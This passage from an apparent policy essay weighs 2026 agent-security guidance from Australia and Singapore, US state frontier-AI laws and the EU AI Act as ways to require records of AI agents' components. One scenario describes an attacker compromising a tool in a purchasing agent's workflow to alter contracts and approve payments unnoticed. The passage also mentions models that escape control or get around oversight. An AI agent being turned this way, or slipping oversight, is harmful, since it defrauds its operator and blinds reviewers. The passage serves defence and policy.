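The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers much of what the indicators require. Under it, operators should keep a registry of agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. They should also keep a registry of third-party components, allow only approved tools and versions, and consult the American guidance on software bills of materials when they buy an agent. Each agent should have only the access its task requires and should never be able to change its own privileges. The guidance contains no numerical limits on components and no requests for usage figures.

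One of its scenarios shows why a single access review isn't enough. A company gives an AI purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at installation. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Looking only at the tool's own permissions would understate the danger, so a reviewer calculating the access indicator should also consider what an attacker controlling the tool could make the rest of the agent do.

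IMDA's framework, which Singapore updated in the same month, is more explicit about accumulation. It lists agent sprawl as a risk and recommends that a central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions, so that the organisation can remove those it no longer needs. Each identity should be traceable to a person, a department or a supervising agent. This register would supply the owner field and part of the access indicator, but it would cover only whole agents, not the skills and memories inside them.

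IMDA also recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a review, such as a new model, a modified tool, a change in the business or a drop in performance. Minor changes get a light review and major ones a full reassessment. Such a rule might have led Knight Capital to retest Power Peg in 2005.

In the framework's case studies, organisations weigh access differently. Singapore's Government Technology Agency first gave its developers coding agents without any MCP servers, on low-risk systems only. It is now gradually adding approved servers, starting with one for the design tool Figma. Stability Solutions, which runs 26 internal agents around the clock, gives them as much information as possible so that they can coordinate. For example, when engineers plan an upgrade, the agents can warn them about a marketing campaign on the same day. Cutting access to the minimum would lose benefits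 like this, which are hard to predict from a list of tasks, and the access indicator does not measure that loss.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable models), and none appears to require a list of an agent's components. California's SB 53, the first of the three, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and to assess catastrophic risks, and it sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 and became the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI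 Safety Law*, 2026).

The gap exists mainly because these laws regulate the companies that train models. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A retailer that buys access to such a model and lets an agent collect tools for two years isn't covered.

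The harm must also be very large. The Illinois text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Knight Capital's loss of $460 million would have fallen well short of the $1 billion threshold, and most failures that idle components might plausibly cause are smaller still.

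Component records could fit into these laws where developers use agents themselves. Under the Illinois text, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of such risk, normally every three months. Those summaries could include the number of long-running internal agents, the share of their components that are idle, and how many of the idle ones can write to live systems. The state would keep the summaries confidential, since a public list of forgotten tools with write access would help attackers.

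The audit required from 2028 could also help. An outside auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and may see any materials reasonably necessary to do so. If the framework promised an inventory of internal agents, the auditor would have to check that the developer kept one. The framework must also explain how the developer incorporates industry best practices. If agent bills of materials became standard practice, a developer would find it awkward to leave them out of its framework.

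In New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years or when the information in it materially changes. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a state office decides the statement's form and the information it requires. The office might be able to ask about internal agents without a new law, though a developer could argue that this goes beyond the statute's purpose. A two-year cycle would also be far too slow to track an agent that quadruples its components in one year.

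The EU AI Act comes closer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of it with the state laws, as rules about risk assessments, reports and incidents. But the Act also regulates AI systems in high-risk areas such as hiring and credit, and under Annex IV the providers of these systems must document how the software components fit together. An agent bill of materials would fit naturally in that documentation. It is less clear how the requirement applies to a skill that the agent writes for itself six months after the provider has completed the documentation.

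The organisation that operates a long-running agent usually holds its usage logs and controls its permissions, so a reporting duty would work best there. The SEC could act against Knight Capital because its rule on risk controls applied to the firm that ran the trading software. Regulators of banks, hospitals and power grids could likewise ask operators for component records, starting with idle components that can write to live systems. Buyers could require a bill of materials in their contracts without waiting for regulators.
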